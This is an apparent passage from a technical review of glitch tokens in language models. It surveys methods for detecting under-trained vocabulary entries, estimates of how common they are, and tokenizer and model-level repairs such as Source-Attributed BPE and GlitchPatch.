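A token whose vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens scores 0, and one whose vector is at right angles to them scores 1. The score works because training pushes the vectors of absent tokens in a common direction. The researcher has to choose the set of unused tokens, $R$, by hand, from sources such as placeholder entries and the thirteen byte values that never occur in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes.

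The prompts in the third step make the token very easy for the model to produce. One gives about twenty identical examples of a device repeating the token, one asks what it means in a format where the answer starts with the token, and one just repeats it over and over. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and only the highest probability the token reaches at any point is used. A token whose probability never reaches 1% is a severe case.

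Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass the test but still cause errors in ordinary use. Others fail even though they appeared often in training, because the model only receives them as input. Jamba, a model from the company AI21, never gave the marker that opens a text a probability above about one in 100 million, but the model's weights clearly showed that the marker had been in the training data.

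### Why the score depends on weight decay

The length score works best if weight decay has shrunk the input vectors of tokens absent from the training data. In OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, decay has brought these vectors close to zero. OLMo v1 was trained without this decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use scores based on its output embeddings.

Ranking tokens by vector length can find under-trained tokens even if their vectors aren't near zero, as long as they are shorter than the others. It also works for GPT-NeoX and Pythia, where tokens absent from the training data keep their short initial length. GPT-J's glitch tokens should be among the shortest too, because they lack the token-specific part of an ordinary embedding.

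Small changes to the score made little difference. In seven models, Land and Bartolo compared several versions, including one that first subtracts the average embedding from every vector. The number of confirmed tokens varied by at most ten in six of the models, but ranged from 2,889 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B.

### A test against real token counts

For most models, outsiders can't check whether the confirmed tokens were rare in training. OLMo is an exception, because its developers gave Land and Bartolo counts of how often each token appeared in the first pass through the training text. All the scores correlated strongly with these counts, even among common tokens.

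Land and Bartolo then ran their prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The 993 top-ranked tokens, 2% of those tested, included 175 of the 191, or 92%. About one in six of the top-ranked tokens were confirmed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest.

The paper's main table gives 178 instead of 175. In the comparison of scores, 175 is the result for the length of the input embedding and 178 is the result for one of the cosine scores, so the main table may report the wrong result. The difference is too small to matter.

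This is the best evidence that the method finds under-trained tokens and not just odd ones, since it compares weights, behaviour and training data in the same model. But OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case because its embeddings are untied and weight decay applies to all of them. Land and Bartolo had no training-data token counts for a model with tied embeddings.

Typically, between 5% and 50% of a model's candidates were confirmed as under-trained, or 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary. Exceptions include Jamba, with only 6 confirmed tokens out of 65,536, and Qwen1.5 32B, with 2,450, or 1.6% of its vocabulary. Those 2,450 were 83% of Qwen's candidates, so there are probably many more under-trained tokens outside the 2% cut-off.

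### Clusters and internal activations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links tokens with similar embeddings into a network and uses the Leiden algorithm to divide the network into tightly connected groups. It prompts the model to find which groups contain glitch tokens, then repeats the process on the suspicious groups. The method requires access to the embeddings and the ability to run the model.

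Absent tokens should form such clusters in tied models and in untied models with weight decay. In an untied model without decay, their input vectors stay scattered, so clustering might work less well. GlitchHunter therefore seems to depend on training details much as the length score does.

Li and colleagues report that the method needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token. Up to 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were really glitch tokens (precision), and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens on average (recall).

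*GlitchProber* (Zhang and Meng, 2024) detects glitch tokens from the model's internal activations, the values that its layers compute while processing a prompt. Zhang and Meng found that glitch tokens produce unusual attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on the others) and unusual values in the middle layers. The tool compresses these measurements into fewer numbers with principal component analysis, then trains a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones.

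The classifier could in principle detect a token whose embedding looks normal but which later layers handle badly. However, it needs access to the internals of a running model and a sample of labelled tokens. If the labels come from a spelling test, the classifier will learn to find tokens that the model can't spell, whether or not they are under-trained.

### Decomposing the output matrix

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* proposes a score that doesn't require running the model at all. It uses only the matrix $W$ of output embeddings, which has one row per token. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent directions ordered by size, gives

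$$W = U S V^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(i) = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{ik}|$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, and $S_k$ is the size of direction $k$. The paper interprets a low score as a sign that a token plays little part in the model's main directions. Since $WV = US$, the numbers $S_k U_{ik}$ are the coordinates of token $i$'s output vector along those directions. The score adds up their absolute values, so it can be read more simply as a measure of the vector's length.

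That makes the score similar to Land and Bartolo's length score, but for output embeddings. The theoretical case for using length is weaker there, because training pushes the output vector of a token absent from the training data in a particular direction, which doesn't necessarily make it short. In GPT2-xl, for example, many anomalous tokens lie unusually far from the centre of the embeddings.

The paper flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average. This gives 9,819 candidates in gpt-oss-120b (4.88% of the vocabulary), 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.87%) and 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B (2.17%). These figures are not counts of glitch tokens, because if the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 2.3% of any vocabulary, even one with no under-trained tokens.

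The results for gpt-oss are nevertheless encouraging. Its average score is 9.95, and the lowest scores, about 0.63, belong to reserved entries that produce no text. Chinese gambling phrases and "植物百科通", a known glitch token, have the next lowest scores, at about 0.87. Finke had found that the Chinese spam phrases did not have exceptionally short input vectors, so estimates of how rare these tokens were may depend on which of the two matrices is used.

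The candidates from the other two models are less convincing. Gemma's lowest-scoring tokens are mainly single characters and control characters, which the paper regards more as redundant entries than as glitch tokens. Qwen's include the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all", which are common in Thai text. The paper concludes that the model hardly uses these words, but did not check this by prompting the model. It also acknowledges that the score still needs to be tested against labelled glitch tokens.

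### Finding glitch tokens in closed models

None of these methods works directly on a model that outsiders can only prompt. For such models, Land and Bartolo took candidate tokens from public tokenizers and from open models with the same vocabulary. They put the strings into a list of made-up passwords in Python code, then asked the model to reformat the code without changing the strings.

Anthropic's published tokenizer for Claude 2 contained long tokens that were fragments of even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these fragments caused errors in Claude 2.1. None affected the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same vocabulary.

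Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, tested the whole vocabulary of GPT-4 with no access to its weights. He told the model to repeat the user's message exactly, sent it one token at a time, and requested a single token in reply. OpenAI's interface also returned the probabilities of the five most likely replies. He flagged a token if it met any of three conditions:

- the entropy of the five probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was above 1;
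- the replies outside the top five had a combined probability above 10%;
- the gap between the two most likely replies was less than 50 percentage points.

The average gap over the whole vocabulary was 96 points, so any flagged token was far from typical. To check the flagged tokens, Waligóra repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1, where the model samples from its probabilities, and ignored differences in spaces and capitals. He found 413 tokens that the model got wrong most of the time and 65 that it got wrong occasionally, together about 0.5% of the vocabulary. Another 1,143 were false alarms, often because the model split its probability between versions of the same word, such as " project" and " PROJECT". The test took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

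One of the confirmed tokens was "atrigesimal". When Waligóra used it as the name of a function in a short program, GPT-4 correctly predicted that the program would print 42, but called the function by five different wrong names in a single answer.

An important limitation of the method is that it relies on the model's uncertainty, so it would miss a token that the model confidently replaces with another word, as ChatGPT did when it answered "distribute". The first scan already returns the most likely reply, so comparing that reply with the token itself would catch these cases without running the model again.

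### Recording which embeddings training updates

A model's developers don't need indirect evidence to find under-trained tokens, because they can record which embeddings receive updates during training. In an untied model, a row of the embedding table has a nonzero gradient only if the batch contains its token, so the training program can count how often this happens for each row. If a token's count is still zero when training ends, the token is untrained, whatever the length of its vector.

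The counter has to track the gradient rather than the change in the weights, because weight decay also changes the rows of absent tokens. Optimizers such as AdamW also keep changing a row for some time after its token last appeared, since each step uses an average of earlier gradients.

*Fishing for Magikarp* notes that every row in a tied model also receives a gradient from its use as an output embedding. A zero gradient therefore can't identify an absent token. The developer can instead count how often each token appears in each batch, which is simpler and gives both the total number of occurrences and the number of batches that contain the token. Both are useful because a string such as "UCHIJ", which a few crash logs repeat many times, could have a high count but appear in very few batches.

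Such a log would settle whether a glitch token is under-trained, which outsiders can only infer, but it can't show how the model will behave. A log of the fine-tuning data would also show which tokens drop out of use after the main training, which Lazić and colleagues could only guess at for Gemma 3.

Land and Bartolo recommend checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, before the main training begins. At that stage the developers can still change the tokenizer.

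### Following the gradient of uncertainty

In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) use gradients to search a trained model's vocabulary for tokens that make the model uncertain. They argue that earlier methods depend on patterns that researchers happened to notice in the embeddings, and may miss glitch tokens that don't fit those patterns. They presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2026.

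The prompt asks the model to repeat a string containing the token $t$, and supplies the beginning of the answer up to the point where the token should appear. The model then gives every vocabulary entry $v$ a probability $P(v \mid t)$ of coming next. The search tries to find tokens with a high entropy:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v P(v \mid t)\log P(v \mid t)$$

The entropy is zero if the model is certain what comes next, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The search proceeds as follows:

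1. Remove special tokens and those that can't be decoded or reached.
2. Start with the token that has the shortest embedding. Calculate its entropy and the gradient of the entropy, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction.
3. Find the 32 untested tokens with the nearest embeddings and estimate the entropy of each from the gradient.
4. Run the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and check whether it can repeat them.
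5. Move to whichever of the eight has the highest actual entropy and repeat from the third step.

If $e_0$ is the embedding of the current token $t_0$ and $e_t$ that of a neighbour, the estimate in the third step is

$$\hat{H}(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (e_t - e_0)$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token had an entropy of 2, and the gradient were (1, −0.5). A neighbour that differs from the current token by (0.3, −0.2) has an estimated entropy of 2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4. One that differs by (−0.1, 0.3) has an estimated entropy of 2 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 1.75. The search would choose to test the first neighbour before the second, and it could make that choice before running the model on either.

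This straight-line estimate is accurate only for small distances, so the search considers only near neighbours. When Wu and colleagues removed that restriction, the method found far fewer glitch tokens. The choice of starting token made little difference.

A token counts as a glitch token only if the model also fails to repeat it in two other prompts, adapted from GlitchHunter and *Fishing for Magikarp*. Wu and colleagues compared how many glitch tokens each method found among the first 2,000 tokens that it proposed:

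| Model | GlitchHunter | *Fishing for Magikarp* | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten models | 93.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner found about 11% more glitch tokens on average than Land and Bartolo's ranking. More than half of that gain came from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which have small vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens. In the other eight models, the gain was only 5%. On Llama 3.1, Land and Bartolo's ranking did better when the search stopped after 1,000 tokens, finding 664 glitch tokens to GlitchMiner's 568. Ranking tokens by their embeddings is therefore nearly as good in most models, and much simpler.

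Li and colleagues' own evaluation found that GlitchHunter had a precision of up to 99%, which is hard to reconcile with the 93 correct tokens out of 2,000 in Wu and colleagues' test. The studies used different models and definitions, and a rule that also counts spelling failures makes high precision easier to reach. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which Wu and colleagues don't discuss. It would take an independent comparison to show how well GlitchHunter works.

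Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens in every model they tested, which supports their choice of entropy as the search objective. Individual glitch tokens can still have low entropy if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. GlitchMiner will detect such a token if it tests it, because it checks the model's answer as well as the entropy, but its search is not directed towards low-entropy tokens.

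GlitchMiner's search also has a limited practical advantage. It needs gradients, so it can't run on closed models, where each query costs money and a smart search would save the most. On open models, it is usually possible to test every token, as Land and Bartolo did with OLMo.

### How many glitch tokens are there?

Published counts differ widely. *Fishing for Magikarp* confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* labels 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as glitch tokens, using the three tasks of GlitchQuiz, a test from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The two models are closely related and have vocabularies of the same size, so most of this fortyfold difference must come from the tests.

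To see whether their results depended on the definition, Tang and colleagues also counted the tokens that fail under narrower rules:

| Rule | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability stays below 1% in repetitive prompts | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
| Fails to repeat the token exactly | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16,579 | 12.9% |
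| Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The spelling task adds 4,846 tokens and the counting task another 5,447. Llama 3.1 can repeat all of these 10,293 tokens correctly. They account for 47% of its supposed glitch tokens and 48% of the gap between 556 and 22,026. Across all ten models that Tang and colleagues tested, a similar share of the glitch tokens, 45%, passed the repetition task.

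Most of these are probably ordinary spelling failures. Tang and colleagues disagree, at least about counting. Because 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes all three tasks, they think counting failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general weakness at counting. But a model that counts letters correctly 88% of the time will fail on many ordinary words, especially long ones.

The larger Llama 3.1 model provides better evidence because it has the same vocabulary as the smaller one, and Meta presumably trained both on much the same text. If tokens failed mainly because they were rare in that text, a similar number should fail in both models.

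| Tokens that fail | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repetition task | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Spelling, but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Only the counting task | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |

The number of tokens that fail only the counting task falls by more than half, while repetition failures barely fall. This would be expected if counting failures depend mostly on the model's general ability and repetition failures more on the tokens themselves. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a larger model might also learn more from a few occurrences of a rare token, but that seems unlikely to help so much more with counting than with repetition.

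The other half of the gap comes from the repetition tests. Land and Bartolo's limit of 2% can't explain much of it, because only 22% of the candidates they tested in Llama 3 failed, and in OLMo a similar ranking missed just 16 tokens. The strictness of the test matters far more. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model gives it almost no probability after many examples. Tang and colleagues prompt the model once, without examples, and require its answer to match the token byte for byte. A token with a 40% probability could fail Tang and colleagues' test and easily pass Land and Bartolo's.

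GlitchMiner's rule lies between the two. It counts a token as a glitch token only if the model's top prediction is wrong in three different prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 1,164 tokens met this condition before the search stopped at 2,000 tokens.

An exact match can also fail for reasons unrelated to training. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even for normal tokens, and Waligóra had to ignore spaces and capitals to avoid false alarms. Tang and colleagues also test tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out. The total of 11,733 doesn't show how many tokens fail for these reasons.

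Prompts can change how many glitch tokens are found, even when the definition of a glitch token stays the same. Li and colleagues also count a token as a glitch token if it fails repetition, spelling or counting, but their prompts include three worked examples and the beginning of the answer. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517, or 4.3%, well below the 12% to 20% that Tang and colleagues report for newer models. The comparison is uncertain because Li and colleagues say in one place that they found the 7,895 with the repetition task alone.

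A good argument for the broader definition is that users care whether a model handles a string correctly, whatever the cause of the failure, and models often failed to copy these tokens in realistic text. But about 55% of the tokens on Tang and colleagues' lists fail the repetition task, so most of the copying errors could come from those tokens and few from the ones that fail only at spelling or counting.

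The 17% figure is much too high as an estimate of how many tokens are under-trained. Counts based on severe failures to repeat a token are far lower and agree fairly well, at 0.4% in Llama 3 8B and OLMo and 0.5% in GPT-4. These may be somewhat too low because the prompts are so forgiving. OLMo would be the best model for settling the question. Researchers could run all three GlitchQuiz tasks on its vocabulary and check whether the tokens that fail only at spelling or counting were rarer in its training text than those that pass.

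## Experiments in preventing and repairing glitch tokens

Researchers can test explanations of glitch tokens by trying to prevent or repair the failures. If a token fails because it was too rare in training, a model whose tokenizer creates fewer rare tokens should have fewer failures. Splitting the same string into several well-trained tokens should also help an existing model.

### Choosing merges that many projects share

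Because a name repeated in one code repository can earn a vocabulary entry, Chizhov and colleagues changed how BPE chooses its next merge. Ordinary BPE takes the pair with the highest frequency $F$. The best version of their method, Source-Attributed BPE, takes the pair with the highest value of

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

where $R$ is the number of repositories that contain the pair and $L$ the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in a single repository scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A pair that occurs only 500 times, but in 50 repositories and three languages, scores about 5,870. Another version keeps the ordinary ranking but skips any pair found in fewer than four languages. This also rules out every longer token built on the pair, since a longer token can't occur in more places than its parts.

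Chizhov and colleagues trained a small model with each tokenizer on the same collection of code, then tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each vocabulary. With ordinary BPE, 640 of them were under-trained, compared with 44 for the best version of the new method. Only the tokenizer differed, so the choice of merges must have caused nearly all of this drop. The real drop may be larger, because almost every token tested in the ordinary vocabulary was under-trained, and there were probably more such tokens outside the test. Removing the 2,000 most suspicious tokens from the ordinary vocabulary did not worsen its compression of text, whereas the new vocabulary's compression began to worsen after it lost as few as 100.

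The remaining failures are mostly intermediate fragments, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". The new rule can't prevent these because they occur in many projects. The rule did not worsen compression, and on unseen code it raised it slightly, from 3.62 to 3.64 bytes per token. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that books or documents could replace repositories for ordinary text, but they tested only code and models of 100 million parameters.

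Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, changed the last part of the vocabulary instead. Their tokenizer covers English, code and 22 Indian languages. It builds the first 90% of its 200,000 entries with ordinary BPE, then allows merges across spaces, so the rest can include phrases like "in the morning". They trained one model with this tokenizer and another with BPE throughout, and gave both some dummy tokens that never occurred in training. They treated the tokens with vectors closest to the average dummy vector as potential glitch tokens, and report "far fewer" with MUTANT. A phrase made of common words is probably more frequent than the word pieces that BPE adds last, which would explain the result. This check uses only the vectors, so it can't confirm that the tokens it flags cause failures.

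### Why fragments are hard to remove

BPE can't build " practitioner" without first building " practition", so developers can't simply delete the fragment. Two earlier methods, PickyBPE and Scaffold-BPE, drop such fragments while building the vocabulary, but Chizhov and colleagues point out that both then need a different procedure for encoding text. On unseen code, PickyBPE used 28,673 of its entries, compared with 29,240 for ordinary BPE and 31,567 for Source-Attributed BPE. PickyBPE may have filled the entries it freed with more names from single projects. Chizhov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

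Removing tokens from a finished model's vocabulary is riskier. Singkul (2026), in *The Vocabulary Tax*, studied developers who trim a model's vocabulary to fit the model on a phone. They usually keep the tokens that occur in a sample of the text they expect and delete the rest. This deletes many fragments, which seldom occur as tokens themselves, and the tokenizer can no longer build the longer tokens that depend on them. For example, if "xyz" is built from "xy" and "xy" is deleted, "xyz" stays in the vocabulary but the tokenizer can never produce it.

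In tests on 22 languages and four tokenizers, a median of 828 kept entries, or 5%, became unreachable. The usual safety check misses this because it counts only deleted tokens. For German text and Qwen's tokenizer, the check's estimate was that 2.4% of tokens would be split differently, but the real figure was 7.1%. Singkul's remedy is to keep both parts of every kept token, the parts of those parts, and so on. This typically increases the number of kept entries by 5.9% and brings the real rate slightly below the check's estimate.

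Splitting familiar tokens into shorter pieces reveals more letters, but it also makes a model's predictions worse. In most of the models Singkul tested, each additional 1% of tokens split differently raised the prediction error per character by about 2.5%.

Developers can also reuse wasted vocabulary entries. In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) replaced some with medical or legal terms. They found that 3% to 4% of the entries in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were under-trained or unreachable, but many of these were needed to build other tokens. They could safely replace only 1,528 entries in Llama, well under half of those that appeared useless, and 3,987 in Qwen.

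### Repairs inside the model

Zhang and colleagues built GlitchProber to detect glitch tokens from a model's activations, but it can also correct those activations. The version that Tang and colleagues tested measures how neurons in the later layers respond to 2,000 reference tokens. When a glitch token produces abnormal values, the tool adjusts the activations of the affected neurons. Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate of 50.06% on five models.

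GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes the glitch token's embedding. It mixes the embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions, and keeps a change only if the model then behaves correctly. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how the model scores the token as output.

Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to the network. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, to a large weight matrix $W$. For an input $x$, the layer computes

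$$Wx + g\,BAx$$

The gate $g$ turns the addition on when the input contains a known glitch token and otherwise keeps it off or nearly off. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain only 32,768 at the size Tang and colleagues used. Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88%.

These methods provide different evidence about why glitch tokens fail. GlitchProber makes a token's activations more typical but adds no information about its spelling or meaning. If the model then repeats the token correctly, the model must already have been able to identify it. GlitchEdit's successes show that changing a single vector can be enough to repair a token, though trying many mixtures makes it more likely that one passes by luck. GlitchCleaner is the least informative, because training can teach a model the right answer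 regardless of why it failed before.

### Deleting the merge rules of glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues looked for a repair that doesn't change the model, so that companies don't have to modify and retest a system already in use. For two models, they first deleted the merge rule that produces each glitch token, which forces the tokenizer to use shorter tokens instead. They then retested the whole vocabulary on repetition, spelling and counting, the three tasks they use to define a glitch token.

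| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% (about 8,110) | 40.73% (about 12,000) |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% (about 10,340) | 6.48% (about 14,180) |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The deletions broke more tokens than they fixed. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure", a token that works normally. Without the merge rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" reaches the model as three tokens, and the model fails the tests on it.

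Splitting the tokens further gave no consistent improvement. When Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules that produce a glitch token's two parts, the share of glitch tokens fixed fell to 33.14% in Llama but rose to 44.23% in Qwen. With one more level of deletion, the share rose to 37.84% in Llama and fell to 38.61% in Qwen. The number of broken normal tokens increased each time.

### GlitchPatch's search for replacements

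GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues built from these findings, avoids this damage by leaving the tokenizer unchanged. After the tokenizer has processed the text, a program replaces the numbers of known glitch tokens with numbers for shorter tokens. The tokenizer has already built "infrastructure" by then, so that word stays intact, and the program replaces "rastructure" only where it remains a separate token.

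To find a replacement, GlitchPatch looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same bytes. Suppose the vocabulary contained "ra", "rast", "structure" and "ructure" as normal tokens. It could then replace "rastructure" with "ra" and "structure", or with "rast" and "ructure". The pieces don't have to be ones that BPE used to build the original token. The search has four steps:

1. Rank the possible sequences by how often the model fails on each piece and each adjacent pair, with a small penalty for length. Keep the best eight.
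2. Put each of these into full prompts, and discard any that fails one of three basic tests on repeating, spelling or counting.
3. Score the rest on twelve more prompts and choose the sequence with the highest score.
4. Test it on four new prompts, and store the replacement only if it passes them all.

With the default settings, the score in the third step is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

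Here $m_+$ is the number of prompts the model passes with the original token, $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failures the replacement corrects, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of passes it turns into failures, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens it adds. Suppose a model passes four of the twelve prompts with the original token. A two-piece replacement that corrects six failures and causes no new ones scores about 0.50. Another that corrects seven but causes one new failure scores only about 0.08. GlitchPatch rejects any sequence that scores 0.05 or less.

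Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.50% in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. The average glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. The program never replaces normal tokens, so by design none of them became glitch tokens. A better test for harm is whether a replacement disturbs the words around it. When Tang and colleagues asked questions about the normal words in a sentence that also contained a repaired token, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

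In the GlitchPatch tests of earlier methods, GlitchCleaner fixed 70.73% of glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58.39% and GlitchProber 24.63%. The rates for GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber are well below those their developers reported, and GlitchCleaner's published rate is slightly higher than GlitchPatch's. The studies used different models and tests, so ranking the methods would require an independent comparison. The earlier methods also damaged few normal tokens. GlitchCleaner damaged the most, 713 out of about 1.58 million across the ten models.

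Some tokens have no possible replacement, including 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Most of that 5% are single bytes or other very short units. GlitchPatch also skips a token if the model fails all twelve prompts with it, because calculating the score would mean dividing by zero. This excludes the most severe cases, which made up only about 0.1% of Qwen's glitch tokens. However, a model could pass some of the prompts by guessing, such as those about whether a token's length is within a given range.

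### Better entries or more visible letters

When GlitchPatch works, the model gives a better answer to the same text with the same weights, so the fault must lie in how the model handles that vocabulary entry, not in the string itself. But shorter tokens also reveal more letters, which could help a model spell or count even if the original token was well trained. A token like " align", which GPT-3 misspelled as A-L-I-N-E, might count as repaired for this reason alone.

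The results by task suggest that visible letters are not the main reason GlitchPatch works. It fixed 82.24% of the tokens that failed repetition, a task that requires no knowledge of letters, and 85.10% of all glitch tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published totals imply that it fixed about 82% of the tokens that failed repetition, 87% of those that failed spelling but not repetition, and 90% of those that failed only counting. These three estimates assume that "fixed" means the same thing in each total. Visible letters may explain some of the difference between them.

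Tang and colleagues also compared GlitchPatch with simpler ways of splitting the same tokens:

| Replacement for each glitch token | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parts that BPE merged last | 38.38% | 41.86% | 43.53% |
| Single characters or bytes | 47.58% | 51.29% | 53.89% |
| Best sequence of pieces BPE used to build it | 72.41% | 73.82% | 76.53% |
| Best sequence from the whole vocabulary | 85.00% | 87.50% | 89.00% |

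Splitting the tokens into single characters fixed only about half of them, though it should have worked best if visible letters were all that mattered. The comparison is not clear-cut, because the smallest units in Llama and Qwen are bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three of them. Long runs of single characters are also unusual in training text, so the unfamiliar input may offset some of the benefit of visible letters.

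The table also shows how much the repair rate depends on choosing a different sequence for each token. In Qwen, GlitchPatch fixed 71.83% of glitch tokens when it tested only the top-ranked sequence and 87.50% when it tested eight. Testing more sequences makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. But the final tests used new wording, and about 98% of Qwen's stored replacements passed them, so chance success on particular prompts can't explain much of the result. They still used the same three tasks as the search, however.

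Tang and colleagues also took measurements that don't depend on spelling. They had another model write passages containing glitch tokens, then measured how well the original models predicted the 32 tokens after each glitch token. GlitchPatch reduced the prediction error on those tokens by an average of 3.8%. It also raised accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about things whose names contain a glitch token. Both results suggest that the models processed the string better, as would be expected if its usual token had a poorly trained vector.

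However, none of these tests shows how often the original token occurred in training. They also can't distinguish a failure to read a token from a failure to write it. For example, GlitchPatch could fix a token like " gmaxwell", which GPT-3 could apparently read but not write, because the model could copy the shorter pieces from the prompt instead of writing the original token.

OLMo's token counts could also help test whether GlitchPatch fixes tokens that were common in training as often as rare ones. If it does, a successful repair would not be a sign of under-training.

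### Practical consequences

Glitch tokens do the most direct harm when a model passes a wrong string to another program. If the model miscopies a product name or database field, a search can return nothing or the wrong record, and a miscopied function name can stop code from running. Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on five models in realistic tasks. It raised the share of sentences copied exactly from 39.5% to 65.7%, and correct use of an identifier in code from 52.6% to 68.3%. Many failures remained, and some may have been unrelated to the glitch token.

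It is less clear how often glitch tokens matter in ordinary use. Li and colleagues classified over 2% of the tokens in real-world datasets as glitch tokens. At that rate, most prompts of 100 tokens would contain at least one. But Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in only 1.9% of the questions on four standard benchmarks. GlitchPatch changed the input in 489 cases across the ten models, which corrected five answers and made two correct answers wrong. Glitch tokens therefore have almost no effect on average benchmark scores, though they can matter a lot to someone whose product or variable name contains one. Researchers also worry that inputs containing glitch tokens can weaken a model's safeguards against harmful output.

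GlitchPatch itself requires little computation. Building the table of replacements took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, and using it slowed responses by less than 0.1% on average. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model's weights or tokenizer.

Under-trained tokens also waste memory, but not much in a large model. Each vocabulary entry in Llama-3.1-8B uses about 8,200 parameters across the input and output embeddings. The 1,528 entries that Balde and colleagues could safely replace therefore account for about 12.5 million parameters, or 0.16% of the model.
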